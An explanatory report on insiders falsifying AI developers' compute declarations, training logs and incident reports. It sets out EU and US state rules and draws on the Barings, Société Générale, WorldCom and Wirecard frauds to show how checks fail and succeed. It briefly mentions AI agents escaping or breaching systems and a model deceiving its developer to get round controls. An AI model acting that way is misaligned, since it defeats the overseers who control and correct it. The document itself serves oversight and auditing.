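# Insider falsification of compute declarations, training logs and incident reports at AI developers

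## The records AI developers keep about themselves, and who checks them

Companies that build large AI models produce most of the records that outsiders use to judge them. Regulators start with these records, which come from the company's own staff and machines, to find out how much computation went into a model, what happened during training, or what went wrong later. Insider falsification is when someone with legitimate access to such a record (an employee, a contractor or an executive) makes it false or incomplete. The European Union and California already require some of these records by law, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027.

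Three kinds of record matter most. A compute declaration is a developer's statement to a regulator or auditor of how much computation it used to train a model, usually counted in arithmetic steps called floating-point operations (FLOP). A training-run log is a mostly machine-written record of one training job: who started it, which chips, code and data it used, how long it ran, and what the result was. An incident report describes a safety or security failure, and the developer keeps it internally or sends it to an authority.

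### Who writes, edits and receives them

A compute declaration is a summary that staff typically prepare by taking figures from engineering and finance and choosing a method of calculation. Managers or lawyers then usually approve the result, so anyone in that chain can change the number before it leaves the company. In the EU, the declaration goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

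Other parties also have records of the same activity. Chip sellers know what they delivered, power companies know how much electricity a data centre used, and cloud companies bill developers for the chips they rent. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, notes that cloud companies already hold detailed data on their customers' workloads for billing and performance monitoring. It adds that this evidence may be worth less where the developer and the cloud company are closely integrated or are the same firm. Google, for instance, trains its models in its own data centres.

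Software writes most of a training log during the run. The engineers who administer the chips and storage can usually edit or delete the log afterwards, unless the company has built it to make changes visible. Regulators do not routinely see it. Erben and colleagues point out that some hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, which makes logs for individual chips unwieldy to submit. They suggest that regulators consider accepting average chip participation and utilisation, together with total running time. This seems administratively sensible, but the regulator would receive only a few numbers that the company had calculated from a log the regulator would not see.

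*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that lawmakers specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, it is hard to tell a year later whether a company deleted a log on its ordinary schedule or somebody deleted it to hide something.

Security or safety staff usually write the first version of an incident report, and managers and lawyers revise it before an authority gets a copy. The best independent record is the one kept by the affected party. GovAI observes that the public learned of the AI incidents of 2026 from independent researchers, AI firms, companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators. An incident that harms nobody outside the developer may leave no independent record.

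### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model could pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold, or of learning that it will, and include the information needed to show this. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation whatever the model's size. Under Annex XI, that documentation must include the computational resources used, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

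Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no number of days. When OpenAI filed one such report, a Commission spokesperson said that these documents must be "quite precise and accurate" but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably leaves out a hack that causes no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Commission guidance does include cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding.

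The American duties come from state statutes: the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) sets out the RAISE Act's deadlines, its *Transparency requirements* (2026) covers false statements, and its *Violations* (2026) covers fines.

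| Law | In effect | Deadline for incident reports | Rule on false statements | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Without undue delay | No inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests | €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover |
| California SB 53 | Now | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management, or about compliance with the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
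| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The EU rule on false statements is the broadest of the four. According to a briefing on the legal-news site Mondaq, the EU can fine developers for intentional or negligent breaches, and an incomplete answer is enough. The three states exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Their bans apply to the developer and do not mention the employee who made the false entry. The fines apply only to large developers, which in California and Illinois means those with annual revenue above $500 million.

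The state laws do not clearly penalize a false compute figure. California's and Illinois's laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but neither state, nor New York, lists training compute among the things a developer must publish about a model. A company that wrongly put its models below the threshold would therefore appear to have no duties under the law, and no missing document would draw attention to the error. It is unclear whether a false figure would in itself count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Illinois has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for false information left uncorrected in a developer's registration statement, and the New York State Senate's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) sets the same penalty. But the Illinois statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, not training compute.

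The state deadlines also depend on the developer's own records. California's 15-day deadline runs from the discovery of the incident. The 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois can run from when the developer learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. In a dispute over whether a report was late, the evidence would probably be a dated internal ticket or chat message.

The report that then goes to the state need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer may amend it later. All three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws, so a company harmed by the event has no right under those laws to obtain the report and compare it with its own logs. The company can file its own report, because each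 state must offer the public a reporting channel. State agencies must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional.

### How a record becomes false

Most of the vocabulary for discussing the records developers keep about themselves, and the checks on those records, comes from financial auditing. A simple example of such a record is the log a restaurant must keep of its fridge temperature, written down twice a day.

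- Omission leaves out something that the record should contain. The fridge broke down on Tuesday, and the book has no entry for Tuesday.
- Misstatement puts a wrong fact in. The thermometer showed 9 degrees and the cook wrote 4.
- Relabelling keeps the facts and changes the category. The cook enters the 9 degrees correctly but marks the fridge as "defrosting", which exempts it from the rule.
- Substitution of evidence offers the checker the wrong object. The inspector asks for a photograph of the thermometer and gets one of the fridge next door.
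- Later alteration changes an entry that was true when someone wrote it. By Monday, Friday's 9 has become a 4.
- Delay delivers a true record too late to be of use. The manager reports the breakdown a month after the customers have eaten the fish.
- Management override sets aside, by senior authority, a control that binds everyone else. Two people must sign each reading, and the owner tells the staff that this week his signature will do.

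Management override overlaps with the other six faults, since it describes how somebody got past a control and the result may be any of the others. At AI developers, relabelling is likely to be the hardest fault to judge, because so much depends on how work and events are categorised. California counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards a model's compute total, so what a company calls a piece of work can affect the total it declares. A "critical safety incident" in the state laws generally requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta judge that no escape by an AI agent so far has clearly met the definition, so a developer that files one under a milder heading may be reading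 the law correctly. An honest error and a lie can also leave the same log entry, so evidence of intent has to come from outside the log.

### Who might do it, and which checks would catch them

Separation of duties means that no one person can both carry out an action and control the record used to check it. At an AI developer, for example, the engineer who runs a training job would not have permission to edit its log. This works best against an employee acting alone, who would have to take the risk of asking a colleague for help to hide a mistake.

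A colluding group gets around this because its members together hold the divided powers. Reconciliation has a better chance of catching them, provided that one of the records comes from outside the group. It means comparing two records of the same activity from different sources and explaining every difference, as a household does with its receipts and bank statement. For compute, the natural unit is the chip-hour, one AI chip available or in use for one hour. Every chip-hour on the cloud company's bill should appear in the developer's logs as training, other work or idle time. In practice, somebody has to set a tolerance, the largest discrepancy the checker will accept without investigating. Erben and colleagues report that the two standard ways of estimating training compute can differ by up to a factor of two, which leaves a lot of room for falsification.

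Falsification by leadership acting for the company is the most difficult case. Executives can reassign duties, instruct the staff who reconcile the records, and decide what information is released outside the company. Erben and colleagues concede that comparing a developer's own estimates with one another would not detect fraudulent reporting, since the developer supplies all the inputs. The useful tool against leadership is external confirmation, in which an auditor obtains evidence directly from a third party. To check a firm's bank balance, for example, an auditor writes to the bank instead of accepting the firm's copy of the statement. The equivalent for compute would be usage data that the cloud company sends straight to the regulator. Erben and colleagues think this is technically feasible but legally difficult, partly because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe.

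Employees who report wrongdoing are the other protection against falsification by leadership. California and Illinois forbid developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the authorities about a violation of the statute or a catastrophic danger. The term covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may well exclude a finance clerk or data-centre engineer who notices a discrepancy in the chip-hours. California's general whistleblower law still applies to such people. Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report. In the EU, the Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat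 deepfakes* (2026).

### What is publicly known

No proven case of an insider falsifying a compute declaration at an AI developer seems to have come to light. Even if that were certain, it would be weak evidence of honesty, because there has been little time for anyone to check a declaration, let alone prove one false. The AI Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, when the unit responsible had 36 people, according to The Next Web. The Office sent its first formal requests for information only on 29 August.

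There is more evidence about incident reports, but it shows gaps rather than proven falsification. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports these remarks and her explanation that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, which would account for gaps without any dishonesty.

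Evidence about deliberate falsification therefore has to come mostly from other fields. Banking, accounting, sport and shipping all have cases in which courts or investigators established how insiders falsified records and how the falsification was discovered.

The comparison has limits. An auditor can check a bank balance against the counterparty's exact figure, while a developer that owns its data centre may be the only party that knows what its chips did. Compute figures are approximations even when reported honestly. The well-documented cases are those in which the falsification eventually failed, so they probably make the checks look more effective than they are. A rogue trader also knew what he had traded, whereas if an AI agent has done something that no one at the company has noticed, the incident report can be wrong even though everyone who worked on it believed it.

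## Traders who controlled their own checks at Barings and Société Générale

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in 1995 after one of its traders hid losses larger than the bank's capital. In 2008 Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, lost €4.9 billion because a trader had secretly made enormous bets on share prices. Both men falsified the records of their own trades. Barings made this easy by letting its trader run the office that kept the records. Société Générale had given that work to separate departments, and their staff queried the trader's entries dozens of times before anyone discovered what he was doing.

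### Barings: one man in charge of both offices

A trading firm's front office makes trades, and its back office settles them by confirming each trade with the other party, handling the payments and entering the result in the books. Nick Leeson ran both at Barings Futures Singapore. The main official account of what followed is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), which the British government laid before Parliament that July. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the inquiry's findings and lists the lack of separation between the two offices first among the failings in Singapore.

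Barings had authorised Leeson to profit from small price differences between the futures exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. (A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now.) A trader who buys on one exchange and sells the same thing on the other loses little if prices move, so managers in London regarded the business as low-risk. Leeson instead spent about two and a half years betting on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices, and kept these trades in an account numbered 88888.

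It was nominally an error account, used for small booking mistakes. According to a report quoted by The Independent, Leeson told staff to shred one copy of the account's statements and bring him the other. At the end of each month he arranged accounting entries that made the balance look small enough to consist of genuine errors, and he balanced the books by recording money that outsiders supposedly owed to Barings.

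According to the inquiry's figures, reported in The Independent, Leeson lost £21 million in 1993, £93 million in the first half of 1994, £92 million in the second half, and £619 million in the first two months of 1995. Including about £2 million lost earlier, the total was £827 million by 27 February, and closing the remaining positions raised it to £927 million. The group's recorded capital was around £350 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that if someone had found the true loss at the end of 1994, when it was a little over £200 million, Barings might have survived.

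### The checks that could have stopped Leeson

Barings' internal auditors examined the Singapore office between 19 July and 1 August 1994. They warned senior management in London about the risk of one man controlling both dealing and settlement, according to National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*. But they also accepted that the general manager "must continue to take an active role" in both the front and back offices, because the back office lacked experienced staff, according to a passage quoted in The Independent. Barings kept Leeson in both jobs. The head of its Singapore office did not come to support separating settlements until February 1995, The Independent reported.

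According to the inquiry's figures, Leeson had lost about £116 million by the end of June 1994, so roughly 86% of the total £827 million loss came later. A new head of settlements would have received the statements that Leeson was having shredded, though perhaps without immediately understanding account 88888.

London could also have found the fraud by following its own money. When a futures position loses value, the exchange demands cash, known as margin. Leeson could falsify his books, but he still needed money from London to pay the exchange. Singapore exchange officials told the Los Angeles Times (1995) that London sent $921 million for margin from the start of January to 24 February 1995. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, who investigated for the Singapore government, found that Baring Securities, another company in the group, received details of the margin calls every day, according to *Baring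 Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*.

Barings did not match each payment to a position and its owner. Clients owed Barings any margin it paid for them, while losses on its own matched trades should have come with similar gains on the other exchange. The Independent's *Bank's report on Barings to slate senior managers* describes controls that did not properly distinguish clients' accounts from the bank's own. In 2003, a High Court judge found that management had kept funding Leeson "without any serious attempt" to investigate why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*. Large payments alone did not prove that anything was wrong, since the authorised business also involved very large positions and margin on two exchanges.

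On 11 January 1995, the Singapore exchange wrote to Barings to demand an explanation of account 88888. The exchange's compliance officer complained that nobody else in Leeson's office seemed to know about the account while he was away, and suggested that Barings itself was financing what was supposed to be a customer's account.

Around the same time, the external auditors, Coopers & Lybrand, found a discrepancy of 7.7 billion yen. They went two weeks without a satisfactory explanation, according to Outlook India's *Lessons From Leeson*. Leeson then told them that Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, an American trading firm, owed Barings the money from a deal he had arranged without permission. The auditors saw a falsified confirmation of the debt and, later, fabricated evidence that the firm had paid it into Barings' account at Citibank. Admitting to one unauthorised deal was a plausible way to hide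 many more. If the auditors had written directly to Spear, Leeds & Kellogg, they would presumably have disproved the story while the bank could perhaps still have been saved.

Earlier auditors had missed the fraud too. The same court found Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audits of the Singapore company for 1992 and 1993 but reduced the damages because Barings was also at fault, according to Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*.

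The British government's inquiry mainly blamed people for failing to do their jobs. The Independent's *Cover-up sealed the fate of Barings* reported that the Singapore government's investigators went further and accused former top executives of deliberately covering up warning signs. If the investigators were right, splitting Leeson's roles late in the affair might have achieved less than it seems, because the people receiving the new settlement manager's warnings would have had reasons to ignore them.

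### How a false explanation closes a break

Accountants use the word "break" for a difference between two records that should agree. Suppose an AI developer rents all its chips from a cloud company and compares the bill with its own logs at the end of March.

| Record | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Cloud company's bill | 1,000,000 |
| Developer's logs | 960,000 |
| Unexplained | 40,000 |

An engineer has left one training job out of the logs. A finance clerk notices that two chip-hour totals don't match and, not knowing why, asks the engineer, who was running the cluster that week. The engineer says the difference was hardware testing, which nobody logs. The clerk enters 40,000 chip-hours of testing, which makes the totals agree, and closes the books for the month.

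The clerk has followed a sensible procedure, because most breaks are honest mistakes and the person who made the mistake can usually explain it fastest. But the totals would have agreed whatever the engineer had called the missing hours, so their agreement didn't test the explanation. The file also looks better than it did before the clerk noticed the break, because anyone who reviews it later will find a break that somebody investigated and resolved.

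Suppose instead that the clerk asks the cloud company what the chips were doing. Its records show 500 chips running together at full load for 80 hours, or 40,000 chip-hours. That looks much more like a training job than a series of tests, and the clerk can now ask the engineer a more informed question.

### Société Générale: separate desks and 74 alerts

Jérôme Kerviel worked on a Société Générale desk that was supposed to keep its exposure to market movements small. From 2005 he took positions well outside his authority, and by 18 January 2008 he had bet €49 billion on rising share indices. To hide these positions, he entered fictitious trades in the opposite direction, so that the real and invented trades appeared to cancel each other out. *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors, counted 947 fictitious trades. His manager checked that the desk's net position stayed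 within its €125 million limit, and with the fictitious trades included, it usually did.

For part of this time Kerviel was hiding a profit. By the end of 2007 his concealed bets had made about €1.5 billion, far more than his official job could explain. They then lost €6.4 billion before the bank finished closing them in January, leaving an overall loss of €4.9 billion. An investigator looking only for concealed losses at the end of 2007 could therefore have found none. Kerviel's bonus gave him a motive to let some of the profit show. According to the inspectors' interim findings in Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee* (2008), his bonus was €60,000 for 2006 and €300,000 for 2007, when he had asked for €600,000.

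Unlike Leeson, Kerviel did not run the back office. An operations division recorded and reconciled the trades, and the accounting and risk divisions made their own checks. The inspectors found 74 e-mail exchanges between June 2006 and January 2008 in which control staff had raised an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10.

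| What staff were checking | Alerts | Directly linked to the fraud | How they handled them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring problems in recording trades, told Kerviel and his superiors, and made sure the figure returned to normal |
| Trading records against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted Kerviel's explanations and corrections, even improbable ones; superiors did not react when told |
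| Trading records against back-office records | 10 | 9 | Followed the procedure, but did not verify his answers or tell superiors |
| Large changes in account balances | 7 | 0 | Checked only that management data explained the balances |
| Details of newly entered trades | 6 | 3 | Followed the procedure, but did not verify his answers or tell superiors |
| Trades between companies in the group | 5 | 5 | Accepted the operations division's explanation that someone had named the wrong counterparty |
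| Settlement, clearing and brokers' fees | 5 | 5 | Cleared the discrepancy, or checked that the fees matched the invoices |
| Exposure to one trading partner | 2 | 2 | Passed the alert to a support team that did not try to understand Kerviel's answer |
| Capital required by regulators | 1 | 1 | Kept asking, which led to the discovery |

Most of these employees did what their procedures required. The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken a procedure that might have revealed the fraud. Settlement clerks had to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel could clear one within hours by cancelling or changing the trade. No procedure required anyone to review cancelled trades or report very large discrepancies to a manager. In June 2007, for example, one accountant queried differences of €1.1 billion and €0.5 billion between Société Générale and a subsidiary, received an explanation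 from operations, and took the matter no further.

An explanation from operations could also come from Kerviel himself. In July 2007 a colleague asked the assistant who handled Kerviel's trades about a discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed his answer back unchanged, so it appeared to come from a separate department. Société Générale's inspectors found that the assistant had entered almost 15% of the fictitious trades, and they suspected him of collusion. They could not question him because of the criminal investigation, so they left the courts to decide whether he had colluded. Even if he had not, repeating what Kerviel told him would have weakened the separation between trading and operations.

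When staff wanted documents, Kerviel sometimes sent forged e-mails from supposed trading partners. The inspectors identified seven of these forgeries. They later searched the bank's e-mail archive and found that he had received nothing from the named senders on the relevant dates. The same search in 2007 would presumably have exposed five of the forgeries.

As at Barings, the unauthorized trading left evidence in the bank's cash flows. From April 2007, Kerviel's main trading account was responsible for an average of a quarter of the net deposits that his division had to provide to its clearing firm in Frankfurt, and for up to 60% in early November. The team that supplied the deposits looked only at the total. A manager five levels above Kerviel received a monthly breakdown of the cost, but the two managers directly above him did not.

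In November 2007 Eurex, the exchange where Kerviel was trading, asked Société Générale about his strategy and mentioned purchases of 6,000 futures contracts, worth nearly €1.2 billion, within two hours. The bank's compliance staff replied with Kerviel's explanations, which nobody had verified.

### How Société Générale found the fraud

On 7 January 2008 the risk department's daily figures showed a very large exposure to one trading partner from eight fictitious trades. An employee asked Kerviel about it and later admitted not understanding his answer. Kerviel cancelled the trades on 9 January, and the risk department considered the matter closed the next day.

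By then, however, the accounting division had its own copy of the trades, which the back office had sent on 8 January for calculating how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks. The eight trades therefore came up again on 15 January, after Kerviel had cancelled them. He told the accountants that a colleague's team had approved his way of recording them, but a member of that team found no trace of approval. At a meeting on 17 January he changed his story about who the trading partner was, and the next day he produced a forged e-mail to support the new version. That evening a manager suggested telephoning the partner, and the call showed that the trade did not exist.

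The inspectors' timeline of those two and a half weeks refers to 28 employees by number. Many of them exchanged e-mails about how to classify the trades before anyone suggested asking the other party whether it had made the trades.

This account comes from the bank's own inspectors, who concluded that Kerviel's superiors did not know how he was hiding his positions or how large they were. Kerviel has always said that they knew, and they have denied it. Mediapart quoted a report whose author found it hard to reconcile the growing number of alerts in 2007 with the idea that Kerviel's direct superior did not know. The inspectors' findings at least show very weak supervision. After the desk's manager resigned in January 2007, the bank did not replace him until April, and in March Kerviel signed off the earnings of his main trading account himself.

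The inspectors don't say how many alerts an honest trader on a busy desk would generate, so it is hard to judge how suspicious Kerviel's 74 were. When they searched the rest of the bank's trading business for similar warning signs, they found 315 people whose activity needed a closer look, and concluded that none of them had used Kerviel's methods. Having one reviewer see all the alerts about a person would probably have helped, but that reviewer would have spent most of their time on innocent people.

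### The matching safeguard for training records

An AI developer that stops engineers from editing their own training logs has roughly the separation of duties that Société Générale had. It also needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to close a discrepancy between records. The engineer responsible should explain the discrepancy, but someone else should check that explanation against a record the engineer did not supply, either directly or through a colleague.

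Doing this for every break would be impractical, because hardware in a large cluster fails so often that honest irregularities are probably common. It seems more realistic to require outside evidence, and a report to a manager outside the project, when a break exceeds a set size or when smaller ones keep recurring around the same person or project. Without the second condition, someone could split a large omission into pieces that each fall below the limit.

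The developer should also copy its logs, as they are written, to a place where the engineers cannot change them, and have somebody review later deletions and amendments. Société Générale's accountants had such a copy only because the file for their capital calculation happened to leave the back office a day before Kerviel cancelled the trades.

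## Executives who overrode the accounts at WorldCom and Wirecard

The false accounts at WorldCom, an American telephone company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, came from people far more senior than Leeson and Kerviel, who deceived the banks they worked for. WorldCom's chief financial officer ordered false entries himself, and German prosecutors accuse Wirecard's former chief executive of helping to invent billions of euros of sales. Separation of duties is weak against people this senior. WorldCom's internal auditors eventually exposed the fraud. At Wirecard, an outside investigator reported that it had been unable to verify the business that had supposedly brought in €1.9 billion, and eight weeks later the company admitted that the money was missing.

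### WorldCom: running costs booked as assets

WorldCom paid other companies to carry its customers' calls and data, and these "line costs" made up about half of its expenses. A running cost like this reduces profit immediately, while the cost of a lasting purchase, such as a cable, can be recorded as an asset and spread over several years. From early 2001 Scott Sullivan, the chief financial officer, had staff move part of the line costs into asset accounts, as if the money had bought cables. WorldCom typically spent more than $50 on line costs for every $100 of revenue but reported about $42.

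Three directors who were new to WorldCom's board investigated the fraud after it came to light. Their *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) traced about $3.5 billion of these entries over five quarters.

| Quarter | Line costs moved to assets | Effect on pre-tax result | How accounting staff responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2001 | $544 million | Larger profit | Recorded the assets without seeing supporting documents |
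| Q2 2001 | $560 million | $159 million profit instead of a $401 million loss | Worked out where the money had come from; one manager began looking for another job |
| Q3 2001 | $743 million | Larger profit | Expected another entry, and received the amount on a Post-it note |
| Q4 2001 | $841 million | $401 million profit instead of a $440 million loss | The same manager refused to take part, and the group that tracked assets left headquarters to make the entry |
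| Q1 2002 | $818 million | $240 million profit instead of a $578 million loss | Several people refused before an accountant at headquarters made the entry |

On 25 June 2002 WorldCom announced that it had improperly transferred $3.852 billion from line costs to assets. It filed for bankruptcy less than a month later. The directors finally counted $9.25 billion of improper entries from 1999 to early 2002, including $7.3 billion in line costs. Much of the difference between the announced figure and the final total came from 1999 and 2000, when managers reduced reported line costs by about $3.3 billion by drawing down money set aside for unpaid bills. They began transferring line costs to assets after those reserves had largely run out.

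### Why ordinary controls did not stop the entries

WorldCom divided the work among three groups. One at its Mississippi headquarters made the entries, another in Texas tracked the company's assets, and a third approved and reported capital spending. Sullivan's entries skipped the normal approval process, so the other two groups had to adjust their records by hand every quarter. As a result, staff in all three groups knew what was happening, and some told each other that it looked wrong.

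The people in Texas had nobody to tell who did not answer to Sullivan, and they understood that internal audit reported to him. Beresford and colleagues learned of only two complaints to the personnel department about unethical accounting. Neither led to action, and both employees who complained left soon afterwards. One employee had doubts but still processed the final entry because he feared that losing his job would put his immigration status at risk.

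An order without supporting documents also didn't look unusual, because the headquarters group routinely made entries of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars based only on a phone call or e-mail from a senior manager. A rule requiring documents for every entry does little if the people who apply it make exceptions whenever an executive asks.

Comparing WorldCom's total spending with its bank statements would not have revealed the fraud, because the company had really paid the bills and had falsified only their category. Suppose an AI developer uses 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, and an executive orders staff to record 0.3 × 10^25 of it as hardware testing. The declared figure falls to 0.9 × 10^25, below the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the cloud company's bill still matches the chip-hours in the developer's logs. Finding the false category requires reading the individual entries and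 checking what evidence supports them.

WorldCom's outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, repeatedly asked for access to the company's computerised general ledger, the main record of all its accounts, and WorldCom staff repeatedly refused. Andersen did not tell the board's audit committee about the refusals or that it rated WorldCom a "maximum risk" client. In August and September 2001, staff moved the false assets out of an account that Andersen planned to examine. Beresford and colleagues thought the timing clearly suggested an attempt to avoid detection. They also found that managers had altered documents before giving them to the auditors.

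### How Cynthia Cooper's team found them

Cynthia Cooper's internal audit department at WorldCom reported mostly to Sullivan and generally did not audit financial reporting until 2002. When it began a review of line costs in July 2001, the company's controller, David Myers, had the employee in charge of ledger security block the auditors from the area that held headquarters' adjustments.

The auditors came close to finding the fraud that December. A background chart for an operational audit of capital spending attributed $2.3 billion to "Corporate" in the first nine months of 2001, about a third of the company's total. The division that ran the entire telephone network had spent $2.9 billion. Glyn Smith, one of Cooper's managers, asked what the corporate projects were. Beresford and colleagues could not establish what answer he received, but the final audit report showed only $174 million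 for "Corporate" and explained the rest in a footnote that mentioned line costs.

Cooper brought a follow-up audit forward to May 2002 and widened it to include some of the accounting. On 29 May a manager explained a gap between two spending reports as "prepaid capacity", a term her team had apparently never heard. He and a colleague said they did not really understand it, although they knew considerably more than they admitted. Sullivan then asked Cooper to wait until the third quarter because management had some things to "clean up" first, but she continued the audit.

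Gene Morse, another of Cooper's managers, gained access to the computerised journal entries and quickly found the first one, because the entries were very large round sums. On 17 June Cooper and Smith asked the accountant who had made an entry what it was for. She sent them to her director, who sent them to Myers. Myers told them that he had no support for the entries and was not going to create any.

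By then Cooper had already told board member Max Bobbitt and the partner in charge at KPMG, the accounting firm that had just replaced Andersen. Sullivan asked Bobbitt to give him the rest of the week before informing the audit committee, but Bobbitt refused. The committee met that day, and WorldCom made its announcement five days later.

Access to the ledger seems to have mattered more than auditing skill. Robert Pierson, a director on the operations side, also found the entries within minutes of getting full access for a different project. Andersen never had access, and Beresford and colleagues saw no evidence that it discovered the entries. Timing also helped Cooper, because the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, had resigned in April and a new outside auditor had no past opinions to defend. The board might have been much less receptive if she had raised the same entries a year earlier.

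At AI developers, the equivalent search is for changes that somebody made to training records after a run ended, on a senior person's instruction and without a supporting job record. WorldCom's operations staff had noticed that the company's published capital spending was much larger than what they were actually spending. Engineers who know roughly how long a training run took could make the same comparison, provided that they see the figure the company declares.

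### Wirecard: proof that came from the wrong people

Wirecard, which processed card payments, said that partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines handled some payments on its behalf, and that trustees held large sums from this business for it in Asian escrow accounts. In 2019 the Financial Times published articles questioning whether much of the business existed. According to an internal spreadsheet the newspaper saw, three partners had produced the equivalent of 95% of Wirecard's 2016 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation.

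In October 2019, Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate the company, whose regular auditor was EY. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) lists the evidence Wirecard could offer, including what EY had received, and the evidence KPMG wanted.

| Question | Evidence available | What KPMG could not get |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sales happen in 2016–2018? | The partners' account statements, contracts and price lists, screenshots of payment volumes, and minutes of meetings with the partners | Data on the individual payments, and the partners' contracts with merchants |
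| Was the money in escrow in 2016–2018? | Confirmations of balances that the partners had given EY | Statements for the escrow accounts, and confirmations from the banks |
| Was it there at the end of 2019? | Two bank confirmations addressed to EY, dated 16 and 17 March 2020 | Confirmations sent directly to KPMG by the bank offices responsible for such requests |

Much of the evidence came from the partners whose business was in doubt. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) claimed that documents from these partners, along with balance confirmations from trustees, verified the sales to the standard of an annual audit. KPMG acknowledged that a forensic investigation sometimes demands more than an annual audit. An auditor can follow the normal procedure for confirming a balance and still learn nothing if the person who replies is colluding with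 the company.

The confirmations dated March 2020 were at least presented as coming from banks. KPMG would not rely on them until it had heard from the banks directly, which the coronavirus pandemic had prevented. It also insisted that the reply come from a neutral office at each bank. This matters because an auditor who writes to a contact supplied by the company may be writing to an accomplice.

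Wirecard gave KPMG some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. Almost everything it supplied was an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate. The NZ Herald quoted KPMG's complaint that it had received no bank statements showing that about €1 billion had arrived at one escrow agent.

The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that KPMG received a forgery when it asked for the authorisation behind a €50 million payment supposedly made from an escrow account in 2018. Police found evidence that Wirecard's former head of accounting had forged documents in early 2020, which then went to KPMG and EY. He denied involvement in the wider fraud. A company asked for a missing document can forge it, so the request should go to whoever would hold the other copy.

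Wirecard gave KPMG more than 200 million payment records for one month, December 2019, taken from Wirecard's own platform. KPMG's unfinished analysis had found no material difference between those records and the accounts, and no significant reason to doubt that the data were authentic. Yet the judges trying the case have since said they have seen no sign that the partner business existed. If they are right, the data and the accounts agreed because both were false. A developer's training logs and its compute declaration could agree for the same reason.

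KPMG concluded that it could not confirm whether the 2016–2018 sales were real or invented. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) told investors that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. The two statements were compatible, but a reader of Wirecard's version could easily have mistaken KPMG's failure to obtain evidence for a clean result. On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that the €1.9 billion was missing, according to the *Fast Track Peer Review Report* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. Wirecard became insolvent the same month.

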